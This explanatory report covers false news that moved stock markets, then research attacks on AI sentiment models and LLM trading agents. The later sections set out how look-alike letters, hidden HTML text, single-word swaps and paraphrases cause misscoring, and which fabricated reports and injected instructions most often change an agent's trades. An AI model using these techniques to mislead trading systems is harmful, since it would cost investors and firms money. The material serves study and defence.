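| 1:07:50 | AP's account reports two explosions and says that President Obama is injured |
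| By 1:10 | The index reaches its low of 1,563.03 |
| 1:10:02 | An AP reporter tweets that hackers have taken over the account |
| 1:10:06 | A correspondent inside the White House tweets that the account seems hacked |
| About 1:13 | The index has recovered |
| 4:00 | The index closes at 1,578.78 |

Twitter suspended the account only after 15 minutes and about 4,000 retweets, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013), so the denials had ended the fall long before the tweet disappeared. The exchanges' automatic halts did not stop the fall, because they would pause trading in most shares only after a 10% drop within five minutes, and large companies such as Apple and Exxon Mobil fell by only about 1%.

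The best-known estimate of the loss is $136 billion. As International Business Times explains, this is the total value of the companies in the index, about $14.6 trillion, multiplied by the 0.93% fall. Other estimates range from $121 billion, in WatersTechnology's *2013 Review*, to $200 billion, in Scientific American's *Twitter Twaddle and the Psychology of Crying (Screaming) Wolf*.

The $136 billion is a paper loss, calculated by valuing every share at the price of the few that traded at the bottom. Anyone who owned shares at 1:07 and still owned them at 1:13 lost almost nothing. Those who sold during the fall lost money to the buyers, who gained when prices recovered. For example, if investors sold $1 billion of shares at an average of 0.5% below the earlier price, they lost $5 million to the buyers. The actual transfer depends on how much people sold and at what prices, and the figure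 measures neither.

Some of the selling may have been automatic. Traders told Wang and colleagues that stop-loss orders, which sell once a price falls to a set level, may have worsened the fall. A paper loss can also become a real one if it prompts a lender to demand repayment of a loan backed by shares, though five minutes leaves little time for that.

### Did programs read the tweet?

Some trading programs could have reacted to the false tweet. Gandel (2013) reports in *Tweet Retreat* that Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters sold news in a form that trading software could use, with scores for positive and negative words. Streambase, a technology company, had let its clients feed tweets into their trading programs since 2009. Gandel also cites an estimate that nearly a third of high-frequency firms were evaluating inputs such as news articles, though these firms may not yet have been trading on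 them.

Two traders told Bloomberg that computers were responsible for the selling. Jonathan Corpina, who worked on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, thought news-reading programs might have started it and other programs had followed. Rick Fier, a trading director, said no human had believed the story. Neither had evidence about who placed the orders. A person who doubts a report may also sell first and check later. Corpina checked the report by phoning a client who worked two blocks from the White House and could see that nothing had happened.

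The best evidence that news-reading programs did not trade first is how long the reaction took. Eric Hunsader of Nanex, a market research firm, told Gandel that the first high-frequency firms did not react until 15 seconds after the tweet. Most trading algorithms respond within milliseconds, and 15 seconds is enough time for a person to read one sentence and sell. Hunsader concluded that people made the first trades and that programs following the price then joined in. The delay does not rule out slower programs, such as one that waits until many accounts have repeated a tweet. Twitter's clock and the exchanges' clocks may also differ by a few seconds. Baldauf and Mollner were unsure how Twitter's times lined up with the Toronto exchange's, so they started their analysis ten seconds early to be safe.

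Another explanation is that traders withdrew their buy orders, so relatively little selling could push prices down. Hunsader said 20% of the market's trading volume disappeared in 20 seconds. Bond futures traders saw the spread widen sharply, according to The Fiscal Times' *How One Phony Tweet Caused Market-Wide Chaos* (2013).

Baldauf and Mollner compared the behavior of fast and slow traders using the Toronto exchange's records for 2,367 securities. They ranked brokers by how often each had been among the first to trade at a new price earlier that day. They also counted the lots (usually 100 shares each) that other traders bought from or sold to each broker's waiting orders. In the half-minute around the tweet, a faster broker's orders filled 11.55 fewer lots per second than a slower broker's, relative to their usual rates. From then until 1:10, the faster broker's orders filled 46.29 more.

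Fast traders therefore seem to have cancelled orders at the old prices and quickly placed new ones at prices that were better for them. This supports the idea that they withdrew, but only for the first seconds, because they traded more than usual during most of the fall. The spread on a Toronto fund that tracks the S&P 500 had nearly always been one cent and was only occasionally wider afterwards, so buyers had not disappeared there. The fast traders' programs could also have reacted to falling US prices without reading the tweet.

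The study is less useful for showing who profited from the hoax. Baldauf and Mollner estimate that a faster broker earned 0.79 Canadian dollars more per second than a slower one from its waiting orders, or about 110 dollars over the 140 seconds studied. They wanted to learn how traders handle real news, so they valued every trade at the 1:10 price, before the recovery. Someone who bought slightly before the low therefore counts as having lost money, even if they sold at a profit three minutes later.

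People probably started the selling, and programs that follow prices probably made it faster, but public data cannot settle the matter. The Toronto records name brokers, each of which may have many clients, and leave about 17% of the trading around the tweet anonymous. Even a full list of clients would not show whether an order came from a person, a program that read the tweet or a program that reacted to the falling price. Telling these apart would require each firm's code and logs. *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* also concludes that the speed of events and the secrecy of the algorithms make causal claims difficult.

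The CFTC investigated trading just before and after the tweet, according to Nextgov's *Commission plans response to market-moving Twitter hack* (2013). Such an inquiry could identify anyone who had bet on a fall in advance. However, Infowarrior's *Twitter Hacking* reports that CFTC commissioner Scott O'Malia had told Congress that month that regulators "know little" about how high-frequency algorithms trade.

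### The Pentagon image of 2023

On the morning of 22 May 2023, Twitter accounts shared an image of black smoke beside a building and claimed it showed an explosion at the Pentagon. Experts thought AI had probably generated it (Michigan Public, 2023). According to the Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023), the accounts that spread it included the Russian state broadcaster RT, the financial blog ZeroHedge and a paid account called Bloomberg Feed, which was unconnected to Bloomberg News. Nick Waters, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, noticed that a fence in the picture merged into the crowd barriers and that no witnesses had posted anything. The local fire department and the Pentagon's police then denied the report.

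The effect on prices was small. An AP fact check published by Dogwood puts the fall in the S&P 500 at 0.3%, while The Express Tribune's *Fake image of Pentagon blast sparks US stock market panic* (2023) gives 0.15% and says the index was positive again by 10:11. WSB-TV quotes a social media post that claimed a $500 billion swing, based on a 30-point fall. With the index near 4,200, a 30-point fall would be 0.7%, more than twice the AP's figure.

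A move of 0.3% soon after the market opens is also fairly ordinary, and Snopes says only that the image may have caused it. Dumas Clarion notes that gold and US government bonds rose briefly at the same time, which makes it more likely that the market was reacting to frightening news. There is no direct evidence about automated trading. A program that reads only text would have reacted to the caption, so the realism of the image probably mattered more for people than for programs.

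### The tariff headline of 2025

The false headline of 7 April 2025 had a far larger effect. That morning, a Fox News interviewer asked Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, whether President Trump would consider a 90-day pause in tariffs. Hassett replied that the president would decide. Euronews (2025) found that about two hours later, an X account with roughly 800 followers posted that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China.

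The report then reached larger outlets within minutes. "Walter Bloomberg", an account with more than 850,000 followers and no link to Bloomberg News, repeated the claim about a minute later (Michigan Public, 2025). The television channel CNBC aired it, and Reuters published it, citing CNBC. At 10:33, a CNBC reporter said the White House had called the claim fake, according to PolitiFact, and Reuters withdrew its story.

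The S&P 500 rose by nearly 6% in the ten minutes from 10:08, adding $2.4 trillion, according to The Journal. Fortune (2025) reports a rise of over 7%, probably measured from a different starting point, and says the index then lost nearly all of it. The episode lasted just over half an hour. The claim was false but plausible, as Trump did announce a 90-day pause for most countries two days later.

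The cause of the first part of the rise is uncertain. Market Realist's *Turns out, an AI-generated fake news has the power* (2026) cites a CNN analysis that dates the first post to 10:11, three minutes after the ten-minute rise began. Either there was an earlier post or prices had begun to recover for another reason.

Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the headlines triggered high-frequency trading. That is plausible, but the report is a newspaper account, not an analysis of orders. People were certainly reacting too, since traders on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange cheered when they heard the rumour. Market Realist emphasises small investors who follow social media.

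According to Market Index, CNBC mentioned the claim at about 10:14 while trying to explain why prices were rising, so the rumour had helped cause the price rise that brought it to a national audience. A trading program that accepted only established outlets, or waited for two of them to agree, could still have bought on the headline, because Reuters was repeating CNBC. Comparing news outlets is a weaker defence than comparing several brokers' price feeds, because outlets often copy one another, while the feeds can all come separately from the exchange.

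### A mistaken post about oil in 2026

On 10 March 2026, the X account of the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, announced that the Navy had escorted an oil tanker through the Strait of Hormuz. Traders had spent days preparing for a long closure of the strait. US crude oil fell by as much as 19%, and a fund tied to oil futures lost $84 million of its market value in ten minutes, according to Fortune (2026). Wright's department deleted the post within minutes, and the White House said that no escort had taken place.

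The false post was an error, not an attack. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the department blamed staff for putting the wrong caption on a video. Bloomberg's *Wright Says He Takes ‘Full Ownership’ for Erroneous Tanker Post* (2026) reports that Wright took responsibility for what he called a miscommunication.

The 19% figure exaggerates the post's effect because oil was already falling, as Bloomberg's *US Didn’t Escort Tanker Through Hormuz, Refuting Wright Post* (2026) notes. US crude still ended the day down 11.9% after the denial, according to Business Today (2026). If Fortune measured the 19% fall from the previous day's close, the price regained about 7 percentage points from its low by the end of the day. That rebound is a rough guide to the post's temporary effect, since other news was also moving the price. It is unknown how much of the selling was automated.

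Checking that a message came from the right account would not have helped here, or in 2013, when hackers controlled the genuine account. All four messages could mislead people as well as programs, unlike the altered wording that researchers design to mislead language models alone.

### False news about single companies

False claims about small companies can be harder to correct than false claims about the White House, because few reporters can check them. *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2023) used an undercover SEC investigation into fraudulent articles on investment websites. The articles increased trading by retail investors and raised share prices. After the SEC made the fraud public, retail investors traded less on all news from these websites, including genuine news. For small firms, trading volume fell by 23.5%. An earlier version, *Fake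 News*, found these effects mainly in small firms with many retail shareholders, so the main victims were probably ordinary investors rather than professional trading systems.

Another study seems to contradict this. Advisor Perspectives (2018) reports that the study compared fake articles on the website Seeking Alpha with a matched control group and found no significant difference in how share prices reacted, and concludes that the market discounted the fake news. But if the control group consisted of genuine articles, which can also move prices, the result could equally mean that investors failed to tell the difference. The companies were also tiny, with an average value of $41.3 million, and large price swings in such shares make an effect harder to detect.

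The published version, *Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction*, reports that fake articles attracted significantly more attention than genuine ones. The comments showed no sign that readers could spot the fakes, and the website's editors were only slightly better at it.

The people most likely to profit are those who take a position before publishing. In 2018, a false report accused the property company Farmland Partners of inventing 310% of its previous year's earnings. Its shares fell by more than 40% in a day, and people behind the report had shorted them beforehand, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *The rising threat of fake news in financial markets*. According to the same page, Austin Moss and Betty Liu studied 125,475 articles and found that writers of fake news chose companies with complicated accounts and published most in the days before earnings announcements,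 when investors were paying attention but had no new figures to check.

Company insiders may sometimes be involved in false reports. *Fake News in Financial Markets*, an early draft by Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, found that insider trading and press releases at small and medium-sized firms coincided with fake articles, but treats this only as a hint of manipulation.

Price moves after ordinary news would also favour someone who buys early. Kargarzadeh (2026), in *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News*, analysed 4.57 million articles about roughly 3,000 US stocks. The average price move in the direction of the news was 2.8 times as large at the end of the publication day as it was 20 days later. Prices kept moving in the same direction after reports of earnings and other figures, but they tended to reverse after softer stories, such as product launches. A program that buys after reading a soft story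 may therefore buy near the peak, possibly from the story's writer.

A correction may not undo the effect of a false report either. Newmoney's *Πείραμα Musolff* describes a 2026 experiment in which investors were told that an analyst had raised a company's target price, and then that the news concerned a different company. They easily disregarded the number alone, but when it came with a short, persuasive story about good management, they still rated the company more highly after the correction.

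Software may be better than people at finding such articles, since machine-learning programs identified the fake Seeking Alpha articles. But their writers were not trying to evade a detector, and a future attacker could test articles against one before publishing. A detector would also miss text that moves prices without being false. In February 2026, Citrini Research published a fictional account of AI damaging the economy by 2028. IBM, which the account named, fell 13% the next trading day. Small (2026) points out in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points. Was a Viral AI Report to Blame?* that worries about trade policy also contributed to that day's losses.

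## Altered tweets and headlines that mislead sentiment models

An attacker can alter a true tweet or headline so that people read it as before but a sentiment model scores it wrongly. Researchers have done this by swapping words, substituting letters from another alphabet, inserting hidden text and using ordinary rewording, always in experiments on recorded data.

### From a headline to an order

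A program that trades on news has to identify which company a headline concerns and whether the news is good or bad. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) built a system that uses a language model for both steps. It matches each headline to one of ten large US stocks, or discards it if none fits. It then scores the headline's sentiment from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), averages each stock's scores for the day, and averages those daily figures over the last seven days.

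A separate LSTM forecasts each stock's price for the next day from 50 days of prices and trading volumes. The system combines the two signals:

combined score = a × forecast price change + b × seven-day sentiment

The weights a and b add up to 1. The system buys if the score is above a threshold, sells short if it is below the negative of that threshold, and otherwise holds cash. It trades when the market next opens.

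Suppose a is 0.95, b is 0.05 and the threshold is 0.02. If the LSTM forecasts a 1% rise and the seven-day sentiment is 0.4, the score is 0.0095 + 0.02 = 0.0295, and the system buys. If the sentiment is 0.2 instead, the score is 0.0195, and the system holds cash.

The system in *Large Language Model-Driven Small-Capitalization Trading* (2026) merges related coverage into a summary before scoring its sentiment, so a story does not gain influence just because many outlets repeat it. Other models have no separate sentiment score and feed text and prices into a single network that predicts whether a stock will rise or fall.

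### One changed word in a quoted tweet

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, attacked Stocknet, FinGRU and FinLSTM, three models of this single-network type, using data on 88 stocks from 2014 to 2016. An attacker cannot edit other people's tweets but can quote one and post a slightly altered copy. The copy mentions the same company, so a program that collects tweets about that company will probably collect it too.

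The attacker has to choose which tweet to quote, which word to change and which synonym to use. A gradient cannot guide these choices directly, because a word is either replaced or not. Xie and colleagues therefore allowed partial replacements by giving every option a weight between zero and one. Their program adjusted the weights to increase the model's error, then kept the options with the largest weights. A second version chose the tweet, word and synonym in alternating steps.

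The table shows how often one altered tweet, with one word replaced, reversed a correct prediction:

| Model | Random change | All choices together | Alternating steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocknet | 4.5% | 16.8% | 11.8% |
| FinGRU | 5.1% | 16.4% | 14.1% |
| FinLSTM | 11.9% | 16.5% | 19.7% |

Altering more tweets or words made the attack only slightly more effective. Replacing the original tweet worked much better than adding an altered copy, probably because adding a copy leaves the original among the model's inputs.

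Even these low rates can matter, because the best models of this kind are right only about 60% of the time, according to Xie and colleagues. Reversing 16.8% of a model's correct predictions would reduce 60% accuracy to 50%, no better than a coin toss. However, an attacker would have to know the next day's price to target only correct predictions. If the attack reversed 16.8% of all predictions, it would also correct some wrong ones, and accuracy would fall only to about 57%.

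The same problem probably affects the trading test. A simulated investor with $10,000 bought the stocks that Stocknet expected to rise and sold them a day later. After about two years, the portfolio was worth 75% of its starting value without the attack and 43% with it. IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet* gives slightly different final values of $7,000 and $3,800. The strategy lost money even without the attack, and the test probably overstates the extra loss if the attacker again targeted only correct predictions.

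Dakuo Wang, one of the researchers, told IBM Research that a manipulator would not need access to an investor's model, only a few hundred fake accounts. The experiment does not show this, because the program used the gradient of the victim's model to choose its words. The researchers also said that the three models came from academics and that trading firms probably did not use them directly.

Some of the changes would not fool a person. In one tweet, "Top Buy Stocks" became "Top unsettled Stocks", which changes the meaning, and another altered tweet began "Shoulder and Shakers". Such changes could still work if nobody reads the tweets the program collects.

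### Look-alike letters and hidden text

Rizvani and colleagues tested two changes that leave a headline looking the same to a reader. The first uses look-alike letters. Computers store each character as a number, and the Cyrillic letter А has a different number from the Latin A even though they look the same. If an attacker swaps such letters into a company's name, the language model may not recognise the company, and the system then discards the headline.

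The second change adds hidden text. An attacker can use a web page's formatting code, which controls what appears on the screen, to hide a phrase inside a headline. Software that reads the page's code receives the phrase along with the visible words. The experiment used a phrase about losses and layoffs. This is a form of information injection, because the phrase contains no instructions.

The main test used FinBERT, a fairly small language model trained to classify financial text as positive, negative or neutral. The look-alike letters prevented a correct match for 5,957 of 6,012 headlines, and the hidden phrase reversed the sentiment FinBERT assigned to 65.6%.

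On 1 August 2024, for example, the hidden phrase lowered the average score of nine Nvidia headlines from about 0.50 to −0.89. That reduces a seven-day average by about 0.2, enough to cancel the purchase in the worked example above.

### What one day of altered headlines cost

The backtest ran from February 2024 to April 2025 with $1 million of starting capital. Without an attack, the system gained 19.22%, compared with 7.9% for the LSTM alone. Each attack altered the headlines about one stock on one day and left everything else unchanged. Rizvani and colleagues repeated this for every stock and every day with news, about 8,000 runs.

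| Effect on the 14-month return | Look-alike letters | Hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Average, all stocks and days | −3.67 points | −3.18 points |
| Average, Nvidia only | −1.7 points | −3.2 points |
| Worst case | −17.7 points | −17.7 points |

The worst-case loss covers the whole 14 months, although the paper's abstract describes it as a drop in annual returns. That loss would have reduced the gain from 19.22% to about 1.5%. The average loss from look-alike letters was about a fifth as large, or $36,700 on the $1 million. Since the system usually still made a profit, its owner would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

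Both worst cases came from altering Tesla's headlines on 28 February 2024. One attack removed the news and the other made it negative, but both reduced the final return by the same amount, so they probably changed the same order. The effect then carried over into later trades, as in the team's earlier experiment with altered prices. An attacker could not have counted on causing a loss, because using look-alike letters in Nvidia's headlines one day later would have raised the final return by 4.58 points.

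The average loss also seems too large to come directly from one day's missing news. Adding 14 months of headlines about ten stocks to the LSTM had raised the return by 11.3 points, but removing one stock's headlines for one day lowered it by almost a third of that amount on average. Most of the loss probably came from the chain of later trades.

The losses from this chain were much larger than the gains, although one might expect it to help about as often as it hurts. The original run may have been lucky, so that most departures from it did worse. Rizvani and colleagues could test this by randomly changing the headlines' scores by small amounts instead of running an attack.

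They also tried nine other language models in place of FinBERT. The table shows six of the ten models. Its last column gives the average size of the change in return, counting gains and losses alike.

| Model | Return without attack | Headlines matched, before and after look-alikes | Sentiment reversed by hidden text | Average change from look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinLLaMA | 19.5% | 91% → 11% | 85% | 3.9 points |
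| FinBERT | 19.2% | 90% → 1% | 66% | 4.5 points |
| FinGPT | 17.0% | 93% → 13% | 84% | 4.0 points |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 16.8% | 97% → 88% | 40% | 0.5 points |
| o3 Pro (OpenAI) | 16.5% | 95% → 46% | 86% | 2.2 points |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 15.8% | 95% → 50% | 43% | 2.0 points |

Rizvani and colleagues attribute o3's resistance to its reasoning, which let it recognise and correct the Cyrillic letters. But o3 Pro also reasons and did much worse, so reasoning cannot be the whole explanation. They also see a trade-off between robustness and profit, since the most robust model was not the most profitable. However, o3 earned only 2.7 points less than FinLLaMA, a smaller gap than one altered day typically caused, so the ranking by profit may be due to chance.

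The hidden phrase reversed 40% of headlines for o3 and 45% for GPT-4o, but it affected the trading system's results on 9% of days with o3 and 60% with GPT-4o. The paper does not explain why the second gap is so much larger. The tests took place in mid-2025, so they do not show how newer models would perform.

### Could an attacker alter the headlines?

The attacker in this study could be a dishonest editor, an intruder between the publisher and the trading system, or someone inside a news vendor, though Rizvani and colleagues consider this last possibility very unlikely. The attacker needs to know only one stock that the system trades. The researchers took headlines from the vendor Refinitiv and altered them just before the language model read them. They did not test whether the changes would survive publication and delivery.

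The researchers checked whether common software removes hidden text and look-alike letters. Scrapy, BeautifulSoup and Cheerio, three popular tools for extracting text from web pages, keep hidden text by default, while a fourth, newspaper3k, removes some of it. None of them converts look-alike letters. The trading platforms QuantConnect and OpenBB and the backtesting program Backtrader also did little or no cleaning. Altered text could therefore pass through these tools, although trading firms may add their own filters. The researchers reported the weakness to the platforms' maintainers in September 2025.

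The researchers also surveyed 27 people who work in finance, mostly at asset managers and hedge funds:

- 19 called the use of AI for sentiment analysis or news-driven trading at least somewhat common in their industry.
- 9 said they used it, or planned to, for scoring news sentiment.
- 24 thought it somewhat or very realistic that manipulated news could cause a wrong trade.
- 16 said that data providers prepared their news.

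The researchers chose whom to invite, and only a third replied, so the sample may overrepresent people interested in the subject. The last answer makes the attack seem less practical, because if most firms buy their news from a vendor, weaknesses in web-scraping tools matter less and the altered headline has to get past the vendor's processing. Rizvani and colleagues do not know whether vendors clean their headlines.

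The investment blog klementoninvesting argues in *tripping up sentiment indicators* that an attacker would have to break into a fund's data feed, because funds typically take their text from real tweets and official sources. That is a good reason to doubt attacks by outsiders, but a company writes its own announcements and would not need to break in. Rizvani and colleagues cite an earlier suggestion that a dishonest company could disguise bad news in its financial filings so that analysts' search software misses it. Look-alike letters could do this, and the company would have a much clearer motive than someone who only wants a stranger's trading system to earn less.

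### Rewording that keeps the meaning

A company could also try to influence its score through its choice of words. Companies already adapt their disclosures to the programs that read them, according to *Sentiment spin* (Leippold, 2023). Leippold used the language model GPT-3 to reword negative sentences from the Financial PhraseBank, a collection of about 5,000 labelled sentences from financial news. The reworded sentences misled keyword-based sentiment measures nearly 99% of the time.

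Models such as FinBERT consider words in context, which should make them harder to fool. Leippold and Turetken (2024), in *Battle of Transformers*, found that rewording still changed many of their answers. The financial writer tommijohnsen, in *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, reviews the version published in 2026 and explains the method. GPT-4o writes 25 versions of a sentence, and the program ranks them by

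similarity to the original according to GPT-4o ÷ similarity according to the target model

An altered version ranks highly if GPT-4o treats it as nearly the same as the original sentence and the target model treats it as different. GPT-4o then checks that the sentiment has not changed, so the results depend partly on that check.

The attack cut FinBERT's accuracy on the Financial PhraseBank from 97.2% to 71.0%, even though those sentences were in its training data. FinGPT's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 78.5%. On two other datasets, the attack changed FinBERT's output for about half of the sentences. The output often depended on single words. For example, FinBERT scored a loss that "narrowed" as good news and a loss that "fell" as bad news.

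A change from positive to neutral might only prevent a trade, while a change from positive to negative could reverse it. FinGPT mostly made the first kind of error, and FinBERT made the second more often. Both errors would help someone betting against a company more than the company itself, which would want models to rate bad news favorably.

The review calls this a black-box attack, but the 2024 paper calls it white-box. White-box seems more accurate, because the ranking uses the target model's own measure of similarity. An attacker could realistically have this access, since FinBERT is publicly available.

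*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) analyses mathematically why these rewordings work. Rewording can move a sentence a long way in FinBERT's internal representation even when a general model of meaning measures hardly any change. FinBERT's answer changes if the sentence crosses the boundary between two labels.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models*, added text to a sentence instead of rewording it. Their program uses the model's gradient to find a string of word fragments that makes the model give the wrong answer. The string is usually gibberish, so a second language model turns it into fluent text. Across four models and three datasets, the attack succeeded in 84.5% to 93.4% of cases. When the program searched for the string at random, the attack succeeded against FinBERT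 only 12.3% of the time, so adding just any fluent text was not enough.

The attack probably does not always preserve meaning. Liu and colleagues measured similarity in meaning with a score that averaged 0.85 out of 1, but a short addition can reverse a sentence's financial message while leaving most of the wording intact. In that case, the model's changed answer would be correct.

Liu and colleagues mainly tested effects on sentiment labels, not share prices, despite their paper's title. They also attacked three AI systems for financial analysis, including FinRobot, whose accuracy fell from 89% to 36% with one of its language models. They did not measure trading losses. The attack requires access to the model's internals.

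### Cleaning the text and other defences

Text normalisation, which converts different forms of a character into one standard form, is the most direct defence against look-alike letters. Rizvani and colleagues wrote a filter that changes Cyrillic look-alikes back into Latin letters. It undid their attack every time and took less than a tenth of a second per headline.

The filter had an advantage because it was given the exact substitutions the attacker used. Other characters can also pass for letters, such as a vertical bar for a lowercase L, but replacing every bar would damage genuine headlines that use bars as separators. The standard normalisation built into most programming languages would not be enough, because it treats Cyrillic and Latin letters as different characters. A filter could instead flag words that mix alphabets, but it would miss Exxon Mobil's stock symbol, XOM, if all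 three letters were replaced with Cyrillic lookalikes. For English-language news, rejecting every headline that contains Cyrillic would be simpler and safer.

Cleaning the text is probably a more reliable defence against look-alike letters than training a model to cope with them. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025) describes a contest to detect machine-written text. Entrants had the code for the attacks, but look-alike letters were still hard to handle without cleaning the text first. Synonyms and paraphrases were also difficult, and this cleaning does nothing against them because every character is genuine.

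Hidden text needs a different filter that keeps only what a reader would see. Removing text that the page marks as hidden is easy, but an attacker can also make the letters too small to see or almost the same colour as the background. Rizvani and colleagues recommend that vendors store each headline both as code and as displayed on the screen, so investigators can compare them. Software could also read the headline from an image of the page, but they note that recent research found this unreliable.

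Liu and colleagues tested three defences against their added text:

| Defence for FinBERT | Success of their attack | Success of an older gradient-based attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 75.4% |
| Rejecting text that a language model finds improbable | 88.0% | 60.5% |
| A program trained to detect attacks | 85.0% | 55.0% |
| Adversarial training | 75.0% | 40.0% |

The first filter works best against gibberish, so most fluent text passes it. Adversarial training helped most, and it might have helped more if it had included examples of this attack.

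The review of Leippold and Turetken's work lists three defenses against rewording: adversarial training, combining several different models, and converting sentences to a standard form before scoring them. The last would be difficult because financial writing has no agreed standard form. Merging repeated coverage of an event into a single summary might weaken the quoted-tweet attack, since the altered copy would probably be merged with the original. It would not help if the altered report were the only one.

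A trading firm could also compare copies of the same headline from several sources. This would reveal a change made on the way to one of them, but not one made by the original publisher. None of these text filters can stop a false claim written in plain words. For such claims, Wang and Saxena recommend verifying where the news came from and limiting the size of the resulting trade.

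## Fabricated news given to language-model trading agents

Wang and Saxena measured how often plainly worded false claims change a trading agent's decisions. Their attacker can only post text where the agent's news feed will collect it, such as a social media site or an investor forum. The attacker does not know the agent's model or instructions and has no money to trade with. The hackers behind the false AP tweet of 2013 had an advantage over this attacker because they controlled a trusted account.

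### False evidence and false instructions

An attacker using prompt injection might tell a trading agent to forget its strategy and sell everything, while one using information injection might give it a false report that a company's chief executive has been arrested. An agent that sells after reading this report is still following its developer's instructions to trade on news.

Many defences against prompt injection look for text that resembles a command, so they can miss a false news report, which contains none. A fixed goal also protects the agent less against false news than against injected commands. An order to abandon the strategy conflicts with that goal, but a false report looks like useful information for pursuing it.

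### The test agent

Wang and Saxena built their agent from 130 lines of code around a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. For each decision, the agent receives a stock's price and technical indicators (figures calculated from past prices and volumes), its current position, its available cash and a news feed. It follows trends and leans towards buying when the price is above its recent averages. It replies with an action (buy, sell or hold), a number of shares and two prices at which to close the trade. The researchers chose this model because news quickly loses its trading value and a retail customer would want each decision to cost almost nothing.

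They measured the attacks as

success rate = runs with a different action or number of shares ÷ all runs

where "different" means different from the agent's decision on the same data without the attack. A planned purchase that becomes a hold therefore counts as a success, even if the attacker wanted a sale. About 95% of the successful runs in the main test changed the action, and the rest changed only the number of shares.

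The main test covered 15 US stocks, including Apple, Amazon and Exxon Mobil. It used 25 false messages and 20 instruction-style ones, with ten runs for each combination of message and stock, or 6,750 runs. Further tests brought the total to about 10,000 decisions. The repetitions add little evidence because the researchers set the model to answer with very little randomness. The 3,750 runs with false messages contain only 375 distinct combinations, all from one trading day.

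The agent did not change its decision in any of 150 runs without an attack, so random variation cannot explain the results. However, those runs added no text, so they do not show how often a harmless extra news item would have changed the decision, a limitation that Wang and Saxena acknowledge.

### Which decisions changed

False information changed 61.7% of decisions and instruction-style attacks changed 13.8%.

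| Type of message | Success rate |
|---|---|
| False report of a specific event | 79.1% |
| Fake technical indicators | 64.8% |
| Several invented sources that agree | 61.6% |
| One-sided selection of evidence | 52.5% |
| Vague claims about the market's mood | 50.7% |
| Instructions that claim authority over the agent | 22.8% |
| Instructions to behave differently | 16.9% |
| Instructions to bypass the trading rules | 8.9% |
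| Instructions to misuse tools | 6.7% |

The attack in the last row could not work as intended because the agent had no tools to misuse. Excluding that row, the average for instructions is 16.2%. Two of the false reports changed the decision in every run on all 15 stocks.

The choice of stock mattered more than the type of false message. Success rates ranged from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon, partly because of what the agent already planned to do. False information changed 68% of decisions on the ten stocks that the agent planned to leave alone, and 48% on the five it planned to buy. The difference was largest for fake indicators, which changed 91% of decisions not to trade but only 12% of planned purchases, which the real indicators already supported. False reports of events had the opposite pattern, changing 100% of planned purchases and 69% of decisions not to trade.

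Amazon, Netflix and the data-centre company Nebius were the three stocks most affected by false information and also by instructions, which changed 36% to 54% of decisions on them. The agent may have been close to choosing differently on these stocks, so that almost any extra text could have changed its decision.

In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) found that neutral text can have a large effect on language models that read news and estimate the probability of future events. They added articles to an archive of 17.4 million and asked 500 questions whose answers were already known. Five false articles per question moved 74% of one model's "no" forecasts above 50%, while five balanced articles on the same subject moved 30%. Even without an attack, all the models scored worse than someone who always answered 15%, the share of questions that turned out "yes". The results may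 therefore exaggerate how easily added articles would sway a good forecaster, but they show why Wang and Saxena's test needed neutral news for comparison.

An attacker benefits from changing an agent's decision mainly if the direction of the change is predictable. Wang and Saxena tested this with messages about 22 kinds of event. The messages changed 543 of 990 decisions, and the agent took the intended action in 474 cases, or 48% of all runs. In another 60, it cancelled a planned purchase but did not sell. False regulatory news worked best, at 67%, and vague stories about sentiment worked worst, at 26%.

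False reports about a company other than the one the agent was considering changed only 7% of its decisions. In a smaller test, false reports changed 28% of decisions by a cautious version of the agent and 70% by an aggressive version. Caution fully protected the agent on the three stocks it planned to leave alone, but gave no protection on the two it planned to buy.

The success measure can also make an agent appear safe. In one test, no attack changed the agent's decision about a stock it already owned. But the agent had planned to sell in every case even without an attack, so a false report that encouraged selling could not count as a success.

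### Sources and urgency

One false report of a chief executive's arrest changed the agent's decision in every run. When Wang and Saxena removed either the reference to its source or its urgent wording, the report never changed the decision. They conclude that the agent responds to signs of credibility instead of checking the claim. Hedged wording also reduced the attack's success by 60% to 80%.

This evidence is striking but thin. The researchers tested each report on a single stock with five runs per version, and the fall to zero occurred with the arrest report. An agent also changes its action only when the evidence crosses some threshold, so a modest loss of credibility could produce a drop from 100% to 0%. Some of the wording the researchers classed as a source referred to federal investigators or a halt in trading. These details make an arrest more believable, so removing them weakens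 the evidence of an arrest as well as the style.

Lu and Zhang found no such effect in their forecasters. False articles shifted the forecast by about 21 percentage points whether the label named a major news agency or an obscure website. Wang and Saxena suggest that trading agents take a report's source into account while forecasters ignore it. The results may also differ because Lu and Zhang changed only the publisher's label, while Wang and Saxena changed the words of the report.

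### Larger models and unlabelled news

Larger models were less vulnerable, but false information still changed many of their decisions. Wang and Saxena gave three OpenAI models five of the strongest messages on five stocks:

| Model | False events | Claims about mood | Fake indicators | Several invented sources | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
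| GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

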